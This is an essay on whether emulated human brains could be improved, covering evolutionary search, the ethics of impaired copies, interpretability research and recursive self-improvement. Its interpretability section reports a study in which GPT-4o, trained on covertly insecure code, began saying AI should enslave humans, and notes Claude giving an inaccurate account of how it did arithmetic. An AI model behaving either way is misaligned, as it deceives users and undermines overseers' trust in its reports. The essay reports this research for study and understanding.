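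Many important traits also take years to show, including sound judgement, lasting friendships and resistance to delayed madness. At the estimated $8,000 per subjective hour on current chips, a one-hour test of 1,000 variants costs $8 million, while a one-year test costs about $70 billion. Engineers could reduce the cost by giving every variant a short test and only the best few a long one. But this would miss any variant that starts badly and does well later, and each round would still last as long as its longest test. Twenty rounds with five-year tests would take 100 subjective years, or 20 years of clock time if the emulations ran at five times human speed.

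### Hanson and his critics

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, expected people to stay much the same inside, with the same kinds of motives and abilities, because understanding of the brain would be limited. He pointed out that evolution mostly left the brain's old, complex systems alone and added new parts around them.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson again expects random changes to do harm and says that emulations can't be usefully reorganised "beyond a limited set of tweaks". That set could still be large, since the book considers a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available. According to a 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double IQ before returns diminish. Doubling an average IQ of 100 would give 200, a score that only about one person in 80 billion would reach on the usual scale.

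Some critics think that evolutionary search could go much further and produce superintelligent emulations. They agree that the average random change would do harm, but argue that the search needs to find only a few changes that help. They cite recovery from hemispherectomy and the benefits of electrical stimulation. However, the recovery is evidence of robustness rather than room for improvement, and many of the reported benefits of stimulation have not replicated.

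The critics could make a better argument from the assumption that emulation is possible. Hanson relied on brain states being stable against small disturbances, and any scan will get many synapses slightly wrong. If an emulation works despite these errors, it must also tolerate random changes of about the same size, so engineers could create many variants without ruining most of them. But if such changes do little harm, any improvements they bring may also be small, and only very accurate tests could find them.

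The dispute therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured in a brain. In the example with perfect tests, the best of 1,000 variants gains 1.2 standard deviations if the average change lowers performance by 2, but loses about 0.8 if the average change lowers it by 4. The dispute also depends on whether gains continue over many rounds. The Sudoku results suggest that random changes become more harmful as a system improves, though averaging can keep the search going longer. Researchers could start by measuring these quantities in an emulated mouse.

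The critics themselves worry that a successful search for more intelligent emulations could also change their values if nobody understands how a brain produces intelligence. Some suggest leaving long gaps between rounds or stopping after modest gains. Both precautions require everyone able to run such a search to cooperate, because a less careful group could get ahead.

One critic reports that Hanson was not very confident that evolutionary search would produce only small gains in intelligence, but was more confident that larger gains would not dramatically change a society of emulations. So part of the disagreement is about how smarter emulations would affect the economy, rather than whether anyone could create them.

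### The treatment of failed variants

In the example where the average change makes the emulation 2 standard deviations worse, about 977 of every 1,000 variants are worse than the original. Twenty rounds of 1,000 variants would create more than 19,000 impaired versions of one person. Some would merely be slower at arithmetic, but others might be confused, depressed or in constant pain.

We don't know whether emulations would feel anything. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones, since an emulation might have the same mental properties as the original. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one. By this reasoning, engineers should treat a variant with something like dementia as they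 would a person with dementia.

Operators could pause a suffering variant and store it until someone knows how to help. They would have an advantage over doctors because they would know exactly what they had changed and could try reversing it. But storing a variant forever is no better for it than deleting it, and restarting it without a cure might only prolong its distress.

Pausing could also harm a variant that is not suffering. Gizmodo's report on Sandberg's views raises the question of whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time, so that it could take part in society. A variant that operators run for only an hour a year between tests would have little chance of keeping up a friendship with anyone outside.

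Deletion seems less serious if another copy continues with nearly the same memories. Hanson expects emulations to make copies that do a short task and then end, and to think of this as forgetting the task rather than dying. That view is plausible for an unaltered copy that has lived separately for an hour, but much less so for a variant that has spent five years in a test and made its own friends, because nobody else would have its memories or altered personality.

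Engineers could record every change using little storage. Qiu and colleagues stored only the number that started each variant's sequence of random changes, from which a computer can recreate the variant exactly. But this would recreate an emulated variant as it was before its tests, so everything it experienced during and after them would be lost.

Consent would remove some objections. An emulation might agree to the search because it shares the engineers' goal, because the engineers promise its copies a comfortable retirement, or because it regards the copies as itself. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers groups of emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves. Each copy starts with the original's memories and values, so the original's willingness is good evidence that the copy would agree at first.

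Prior agreement is weaker evidence of consent once the engineers have altered the copy. A variant might become terrified of deletion, or too confused to understand the agreement. If the engineers let it withdraw, they need somewhere for it to live. If they only keep variants that don't object, they are selecting for obedience as well as ability. A variant's continued agreement may then be a result of that selection rather than a sign that its treatment is fair.

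Engineers could reduce the harm by starting with small changes, watching for signs of distress and pausing a variant as soon as they appear. But if they stop a test early, they might miss a recovery or a problem they need to know about. Medical trials face a similar conflict, and usually have an independent committee that can stop them.

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. Evolutionary search illustrates why institutions matter, because people who are horrified by creating thousands of damaged minds will refuse to run such a search, and those who do will tend to be less troubled by the damage. A law could require someone other than the operators to approve each search, decide when a variant's distress is bad enough to stop a test, and secure money to care for the surviving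 variants.

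## Whether full access to an emulated brain would make it understandable

Copying an emulation and testing changes on the copies creates thousands of impaired variants because engineers don't know what a change will do until they try it. If they understood the emulation, they could avoid most of those failures. Digital access would give them plenty of data, but it is less clear that they could use it to understand how the emulation works.

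Understanding an emulated brain here means reverse-engineering it, or working out what its parts compute well enough to predict what a change will do. With full access, engineers can discover the effect of any one change by running the emulation, but access alone does not show them which change would have an effect they want, such as better memory for faces with no loss elsewhere.

### A microprocessor with every part visible

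*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire. The simulated chip could start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which Jonas and Kording treated as three kinds of behaviour.

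| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Groups that store values, invert signals or control registers (small internal memories) | How the groups work together |
| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,560 that every game needs and 1,565 that no game needs | What any of them does |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few that respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
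| Predict one region's activity from another's past activity | Some true influences between regions | Other influences that certainly exist |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | The clock, and the signal for reading or writing memory | What the chip does with either |

None of the methods revealed the cycle that engineering students learn about, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example), stores the result and starts again.

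Removing transistors gave the most misleading results. The remaining 385 transistors do simple, general jobs, such as part of an addition, but they were necessary for some games and not others, which might suggest that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong.

An emulation's engineers could do better than this. Jonas and Kording used standard methods and recorded the chip only while it started three games. They point out that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. It is very hard to make a living brain do only one thing, but engineers could isolate one region in a copy of the emulation and feed it any input they liked.

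On the other hand, the chip should have been much easier to understand than a brain. It is tiny, has one type of component and behaves the same way every time. People understand it because they designed it, and nobody can explain the brain in the same way.

### Features, circuits and interventions

Artificial neural networks are the closest real example of full access to a mind-like system that nobody designed in detail. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains that researchers know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why all that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

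The field that studies this is called interpretability. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something, such as Texas or a rude tone. They then trace circuits, the chains of features and connections that produce a particular behaviour. To check an explanation, they change some of the activity and see whether the output changes as predicted.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this approach to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" the likely next word. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model output "Sacramento".

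That explanation is better than any the methods produced for the microprocessor, because it correctly predicted the effect of a specific change. But it is incomplete, because a second route led directly from Dallas to Austin.

The same research suggests that engineers couldn't learn how an emulation thinks just by asking it. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the answer while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. People are often wrong about their own thinking too, and an emulated person would be no better able to observe their own neurons.

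### How much the methods explain

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a model they understand. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even short prompts took hours of work. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives a much lower figure, saying that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models (quoted in *Media Monitor*, 2026, a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review). The two figures are compatible, because someone could explain many individual answers while knowing very little about the rest of what the model can do.

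Some of the explanations may also be illusory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

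Engineers could apply that advice to an emulation by scrambling the synapses of one copy and analysing it in the same way as an intact copy. If the method explained the scrambled copy just as well, they would know not to trust the method.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand whole AI models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models, so the change doesn't prove that full understanding is out of reach. But engineers selling an emulation might make the same choice and fix particular faults without trying to understand the whole emulation.

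### Whether single neurons are understandable

A brain would be hardest to reverse-engineer if each of its neurons did several unrelated jobs. For years most interpretability researchers thought artificial networks were like this. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead of the original.

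Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. In preliminary checks of one language model, which counted positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs. Many of the odd combinations made sense as the result of gradual growth. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together.

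Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a related model. Given only short written descriptions of what neurons respond to, an AI judge could tell text that would activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with a simulation based on the descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have undone.

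They also found that only strong activity matters much. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised parts, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. That increase is less trivial than it sounds. In models that Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied in 2020, loss was inversely proportional to training computation raised to the power 0.05. By that rule, a model trained with 1/1.029^20, or about 56%, of the computation would have a 2.9% higher loss.

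There is also more to explain at each moment in a bigger network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from 14,000 to 286,000. If a human brain needed only 1% of its 86 billion neurons at any moment, that would still be 860 million.

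A neuron can look more or less confusing depending on whether researchers study what activates it or what it does. A neuron in a language model adds

a × w

to a running total from which the model chooses its next word. Here a is the neuron's activity and w is a fixed list of numbers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work published by Anthropic in November, give the example of a neuron that responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible. These topics seem unrelated, but the software is John the Ripper and the biblical question is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates it does not mention the name.

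Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's activity takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

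The evidence that neurons are not hopelessly tangled is therefore fairly good, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers can understand whole networks. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it did not significantly change the big picture. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet. A description based on text researchers have already tried may not do that.

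Jonas and Kording's methods sorted many of a microprocessor's transistors into sensible groups but did not reveal how the chip ran a program. Similarly, labels for most of an emulation's neurons would help engineers decide where to look, but the engineers would still need to know how the neurons work together.

### From explaining to improving

Even a correct explanation may not show engineers how to improve something. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues used a standard method to locate the layers of a language model that seemed to store particular facts. They then edited the facts at different layers and found that the locations were almost no help in predicting which layer was the best one to edit.

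Interventions can change behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic released with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up very high. It brought the bridge into almost every conversation, which was not an improvement. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that activating chosen neurons can steer a model about as well as methods that require training. But in a 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, telling the model what to do worked better than any of the steering methods tested.

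A few interventions on the internal activity of language models have raised their test scores. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues found places in a model where activity differed between true and false statements. When they shifted that activity towards the pattern for truth, the model's score on questions about common misconceptions rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. In 2025 Constantin Venhoff and colleagues compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason at length. They added the activity patterns for particular reasoning steps to the ordinary models at suitable moments, which closed as much as 91% of the gap in mathematical performance without changing any weights.

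In both cases the model already had most of what it needed. The first had information about the truth but often repeated a popular wrong answer, and the second could carry out reasoning steps but didn't use them at the right time. A similar edit might be valuable in an emulation, since people often know they should check their work and don't. It would bring the emulation closer to its best performance, but these results give no reason to expect much improvement beyond that.

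Steering can also make a model worse in other ways. When Kyle O'Brien and colleagues strengthened features connected with refusing harmful requests in 2024, the model refused more of them but did worse on several unrelated tests. Li and colleagues found that steering a model more strongly towards truth made its answers less helpful. Goodfire's *Understanding and steering Llama 3* describes limiting such losses as one of the main tasks in building a steering tool.

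Researchers have also had trouble fully removing knowledge from models. Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about hacking, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An engineer who tried to delete an emulation's phobia might similarly suppress it only in the situations used for testing.

Some companies hope to use interpretability while a model is still learning. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a long-term plan to shape what a model learns from its training, and cites a reduction in false statements as a very early example. An emulated adult has already done most of its learning, so this approach would work better for new skills than for existing ones.

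### Narrow training with broad effects

One reason for caution about edits comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. The examples contained nothing about morality or politics. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did this about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

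The model did not change in this way when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a computer-security class, so the code alone did not cause the change. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Access to the network helped researchers explain this. Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a feature associated with morally questionable characters, in fiction and elsewhere, became more active in the altered models. Turning it down reduced the bad behaviour, and training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing each neuron before and after such training helps an auditor find hidden behaviour, partly because the training reuses functions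 the network already had.

An emulation might change less from similar training. A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, so it can shift from one character to another. A human adult has had one fairly stable character for decades, and actors can play murderers for years without becoming violent. But nobody has tested what happens when engineers alter a brain's synapses to produce a skill. If they edited an emulated negotiator to bluff better, it would be sensible to check whether the negotiator had also started lying to friends.

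### What would be different in a brain

Evolution gave the brain a structure that offers some useful clues to how it works. Brains have distinct regions and many types of cell, whereas the layers of a language model look much alike. Neuroscientists have studied these regions and cells for more than a century. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to activate one type of neuron in the hypothalamus of mice, and well-fed animals began eating within minutes. Engineers working with an emulation could look up which cells belonged to such a type and start from what biologists already knew about it.

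The genome also limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, argues that the brain has at most hundreds to low thousands of functional parts to explain, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes and those must also build the rest of the body. This limit does not apply to what a person has learned.

Most other differences would make an emulation harder to understand than a language model:

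- **Learning.** Engineers could study a frozen copy, but the running emulation would keep changing, as the place cells in mice did within a week, so their explanation might soon be out of date.
- **Feedback.** For each word, activity in a language model passes through the layers once, in one direction. Brain regions send signals back and forth continuously, and it is hard to say which of two regions caused a change when each has influenced the other many times.
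- **Chemical signals.** Hormones and neuropeptides can reach cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them, so a map of the wiring doesn't show all the routes of influence.
- **Detail in each neuron.** An artificial neuron does a few lines of arithmetic. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network with five to eight layers to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron.

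The function of a neuron in a brain is also harder to put into words. Shone and Dunlap could tell that their neuron promoted "John" because every neuron in a language model contributes to the choice of a word. Most neurons in a brain only affect other neurons, many steps away from anything the person says or does. Engineers could show the emulation thousands of pictures and sentences and record what each neuron responded to, but those responses could mislead them, since the microprocessor also seemed to respond selectively to certain pixels.

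### Emulating a brain without understanding it

All of this assumes that people would not understand the first emulation when they made it. Byrnes doubts this in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), arguing that people will probably have to understand a good deal about how the brain works before they can make any emulation run properly.

Hanson expects the opposite. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, he argues that the brain's main function is to process signals and that evolution made this processing robust, so the physical features that carry signals should be largely separate from everything else in the cell. Artificial ears already work because engineers could identify the relevant signals. In his view, once biologists know how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs, a computer can do the same for every cell and so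 reproduce the behaviour of the whole brain. Hanson thinks biologists will have this knowledge within a thousand years.

The microprocessor supports Hanson's logic. Its simulator works perfectly because the builders knew how the transistors were connected and how each one responds, and that would have been enough even if nobody had known what a program was. Artificial ears are weaker support because they send fairly crude signals to an intact brain, which learns to interpret them. They don't show that engineers could replace the brain itself in the same way.

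Byrnes's main objection is that neurons are not much like transistors. Byrnes gives several examples:

- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. The likely mechanism involves chemical changes in neurons that last for three to eight hours, so researchers who measured those neurons for a few seconds would miss it.
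- In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of them uses its dendrites, normally a neuron's inputs, to send signals.
- Many receptors don't directly open a channel in the cell. They start a chain of chemical reactions that may change how the neuron learns, which genes it uses or which signals it releases.

If there are many such oddities, emulators may have to study as many kinds of component as there are functions to explain. Working from the bottom up could then be harder than reproducing the functions directly. For example, certain neurons release a burst of oxytocin every few minutes while a mother breastfeeds. Someone who only wanted to reproduce that function could describe it in a sentence, but researchers took about twenty years to explain how the cells produce the bursts, even though they knew exactly what they were trying to explain.

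Understanding would also help people find errors. If an emulation behaves oddly and nobody knows what a certain receptor does, they can't tell whether leaving it out caused the problem. Comparing the emulation's activity with recordings from a living brain might locate the problem without explaining it. But nobody could record every neuron in the person they plan to scan, and because scanning destroys the brain, they couldn't make the missing recordings afterward.

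Better scans would help both those who want to emulate brains and those who want to reverse-engineer them. The proposal that prompted Byrnes's essay would expand brain tissue and label its receptors with fluorescent barcodes. According to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, if the proposal fails, the most likely reason is that researchers can't label enough kinds of protein. Byrnes also wants a complete map of a human brain, because reverse-engineering would need one.

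Results since 2023 somewhat support Hanson's side, because the fly simulations reproduce some behaviour without anyone designing the circuits. That behaviour is mostly quick reactions, though, while Byrnes's strongest examples involve changes over hours. Making an emulation that could not learn might therefore require much less understanding. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a version with only the brain's electrical structure might be fairly easy to make and already useful. But it would be a poor candidate for improvement, since it could not learn to use whatever the engineers gave it.

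If Byrnes is right, engineers would partly understand the first full emulation from the start. Byrnes imagines that its code would resemble a complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and sensibly named variables such as "value function". The scan would supply the rest as enormous tables of numbers that hold one person's memories, beliefs and desires, and those numbers would still be unreadable. Engineers might know how to adjust the emulation's learning or weaken its fear of heights without knowing how its knowledge of French worked.

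If Hanson is right, an emulation would be more like the old financial software he compares it to. Byrnes would prefer that outcome for safety reasons. People could run many fast copies of someone sensible, but would have trouble with experiments such as training a new mind with ten times as many cortical neurons and no innate drive except to raise a company's share price.

Even Byrnes does not expect enormous gains from understanding alone. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes says it is plausible that the brain's learning algorithm is already close to the best there is. Engineers who understood the algorithm could save computation by dropping the sense of smell, or could change the emulation's motives and parts of its architecture. Byrnes guesses that all of these changes together might yield less than a tenfold improvement for the same computing power, and that anything radically beyond human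 ability would need far more of it.

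## Whether emulations could improve themselves recursively

Emulations could themselves do the engineering that improves emulations. If an improved emulation is also a better engineer, it may find improvements that earlier engineers missed, and the emulations it improves may find still more. This process, in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find, is called recursive improvement. Estimates of how far engineers could improve an emulation usually leave it out, because they treat the engineers' ability as fixed.

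As Chalmers recounts, the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one cleverer than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the phrase for a rapid rise from modest to superhuman ability. It might begin with a "seed AI", a fairly modest program that can improve its own design. A scanned brain would be a very different starting point, because nobody designed it.

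The argument that emulations could improve themselves in this way needs four premises:

1. Operators can copy emulated researchers and run them fast.
2. These researchers can study and alter emulations.
3. Some of the alterations produce better researchers.
4. The better researchers find further improvements, and these do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

Copying is the safest of these assumptions. Sotala notes that people need two or three decades of upbringing and training before they can do much productive work, while a copy of a digital mind can start as soon as there is hardware to run it. But the hardware may be expensive and may limit emulations to a few times human speed.

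Koene (2011) argues that access to every operation of a mind would let people try out gradual changes to its abilities and even to what it finds rewarding. But an emulated neuroscientist would understand brains no better than a living one. Sotala expects emulations to be harder to modify than designed AI, which people build or train without copying a particular brain. Developers can make designed AI easy to change and let it read its own design documents. Emulations could partly compensate by experimenting on thousands or millions of copies.

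Producing better researchers is harder than producing enhancements in general. Perfect pitch would be an enhancement, but it would not help an emulation improve anyone's brain. Chalmers calls an ability self-amplifying if having more of it makes someone better at creating minds with more of it, and suggests programming as a candidate. For emulations, the important abilities would probably include choosing good experiments and noticing when a result is wrong. Trials of drugs and brain stimulation have mostly measured simpler abilities, such as attention and recall. In the knapsack experiment, which came closer to real problem-solving, stimulants made people search less systematically.

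Whether the process ends in a modest improvement or an explosion depends on the last premise. A strong version of that premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

### Why emulation may not lead further by itself

Chalmers describes three steps to superintelligence. People first create AI as intelligent as an average human, then AI more intelligent than any human, and finally AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A successful emulation of an ordinary person would complete the first step.

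The second step requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but does not qualify because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

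Emulation has the same weakness. A more accurate scan produces a more accurate copy of the same person, and once the copy behaves like the original, further accuracy adds nothing. A comment on the reading guide compares emulation to stealing an advanced technology instead of designing it, which gives the thieves all its abilities at once but doesn't teach them how to build a better one.

Chalmers suggests three ways emulations could still lead to something more intelligent. Large groups of fast emulated researchers might develop it by another method. Scientists might learn from emulations how thinking works and use that to design AI. Or engineers might modify the emulations themselves. Only the last involves improving the emulations, and Chalmers does not describe how to do it. He concludes that emulation would need some other method to supplement it.

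Chalmers also considers whether the human mind is at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse. He thinks this is unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a mind is at a local maximum only if none of these changes improves it. But the same variety makes an improvement harder to find, since it may be one change among billions that make the mind worse. Chalmers adds that designers can go directly to a quite different kind of mind without building the ones in between. They would need to know which kind to build, however, and a mind so different might no longer count as an improved version of the original person.

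### How gains add up

Suppose the first round of improvement raises an emulation's research ability by g points on some scale, and each later round gains a fixed fraction r of what the previous round gained. Unless r is exactly 1, the total gain after n rounds is

g + gr + gr² + … + gr^(n−1) = g(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 − r). If r is 1, every round gains g, so the total grows steadily without limit. If r is above 1, each round gains more than the last. The table gives the totals when the first round gains 10 points.

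| r | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | None |

Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain followed by gains of 5% and 2.5%, which is an r of 0.5. Even if this went on forever, the gains would compound to only about 21%. So emulations could improve themselves recursively without becoming much more intelligent. But when r is close to 1, a small increase in r makes a large difference. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the upper limit from 100 points to 1,000.

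Two opposing effects determine r. Suppose each round makes the researchers p times as productive, but also uses up the easiest improvements, so that the next point of improvement takes d times as much work to find. If every round involves the same amount of research time, then

r = p/d

If p is 1.2 and d is 1.5, r is 0.8. If d is 1.1, r is about 1.09. In practice, r would fall as gains shrink, because each round would add less to the researchers' productivity and p would fall towards 1. The limits in the table are therefore probably too high for any process that starts with r below 1.

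The value of r also depends on how people measure ability, as Chalmers acknowledges. If each generation is 10% more productive than the last, each gain in productivity is 10% larger than the one before, so r is 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the same emulations improve by an equal amount each generation, so r is 1. IQ is an especially poor scale for this purpose because a score shows how rare someone's performance is, not how much research they can do.

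Improvement could be slow even if it had no limit. If each generation of emulations were 10% more productive than the last, they would need 49 generations to become a hundred times as productive. If each generation also had to pass a test lasting five subjective years before replacing the last, this would take 245 subjective years, or 49 years of clock time at a speed factor of 5.

### Faster emulations designing faster computers

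Speed could compound even without gains in intelligence. Chalmers traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. Applied to emulations, the argument is that if emulated researchers need two years to double the speed of computers and then move onto the faster ones, the next doubling would take them one year of clock time, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

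Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. The time needed to build the computers, which Sotala mentions, would matter much sooner. If each new generation takes six months to manufacture, however quickly the emulations design it, ten doublings take about nine years instead of four, and the pace never exceeds one doubling every six months. This would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but the emulations' own speed would hardly affect it.

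Extra speed would also give researchers more time to look for ways to improve minds, which could partly compensate for a low r. But if each round of improvement takes ten times as much research as the last, a thousandfold gain in speed allows only about three more rounds.

### Evidence on whether gains would shrink

Nobody has measured r for emulations, because doing so would take at least two rounds of improvement and no human emulation exists yet. The evidence from drugs, animal circuits and artificial networks is indirect, and most of it suggests that gains would shrink.

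In the earlier dopamine example, a person's score falls by the square of their distance from the best level. If an engineer halves that distance each round, the first round removes three quarters of the original shortfall and the second removes three sixteenths, so r is 0.25. To keep improving the emulation, the engineer has to find other settings that are not yet at their best values.

Trial and error also becomes less productive. Researchers who became ten times as good at running tests would gain little if they still chose changes at random, because the best variant's lead grows slowly with the number tested. Random changes may also do more harm as an emulation improves, as they did to the network in the Sudoku experiment.

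r could be higher mainly because knowledge accumulates. An engineer who learns why one edit worked may be able to predict whether the next ten will. Some improvements may also need several changes at once, and a better researcher might discover a class of such improvements. Some of Hanson's critics suggest that blind search would only have to continue until it produced an emulation clever enough to work out how to improve itself safely. In that case r might be low for many rounds and then jump. Nobody knows how clever such an emulation would have to be, or whether blind search could produce one.

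Sotala relates this to the open question of whether intelligence rests on a compact theory, like relativity, or is more like a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tools. With a compact theory, one discovery could improve many abilities together. If there are hundreds of separate tools, researchers would have to improve them one at a time, and a better tool for recognising faces would not help them improve the one for arithmetic.

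People can keep improving ordinary software for many years when they understand how it works. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster, so the algorithms' speed roughly doubled every year for 15 years. Programmers could read those algorithms and replace them outright. If Hanson is right that the brain is like tangled object code, emulated researchers could do neither with their own minds.

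It is also unclear how much more a slightly cleverer researcher would discover. Chalmers thinks small differences in ability can matter enormously, and contrasts Alan Turing, who helped create the computer, with an average person, who creates nothing comparable. But Turing is an example chosen with hindsight. Hanson has argued that researchers' published output varies much more than anyone could have predicted from their ability beforehand, and that copies of the most successful researchers might do less well in other fields. If so, p is closer to 1 than the Turing example suggests.

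### Superorganisms

Shulman's superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims, might be especially good at improving themselves repeatedly. Shulman estimates that using a fresh, rested copy for every short task might multiply a group's productivity severalfold, but this gain would not compound because a group can make it only once.

Improvements in teaching could compound. The group could teach thousands or millions of copies the same subject by different methods, test them, and use the most successful copies as the starting point for the next generation. These copies might then be better at designing lessons. Unlike editing synapses, teaching changes the brain only through the brain's own learning rules, and it is much less likely to cause madness. Gains would shrink as the copies approached the limit of what a human brain can learn.

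A superorganism might also find it easier to pay for each round of improvement. If a company spends a fortune to create a better emulated lawyer and that lawyer copies itself freely, competition among the copies soon drives fees down to little more than the cost of the hardware, leaving no profit to fund the next improvement. Software companies rely on copyright to prevent this, but members of a superorganism could agree to limit their own numbers.

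Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that starting every copy from a single template would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. The group would then lose most of what its members had learned each time it chose a new template. Experiments with language models give this objection some support, since merging several improved variants into one model produced little improvement or made the model worse.

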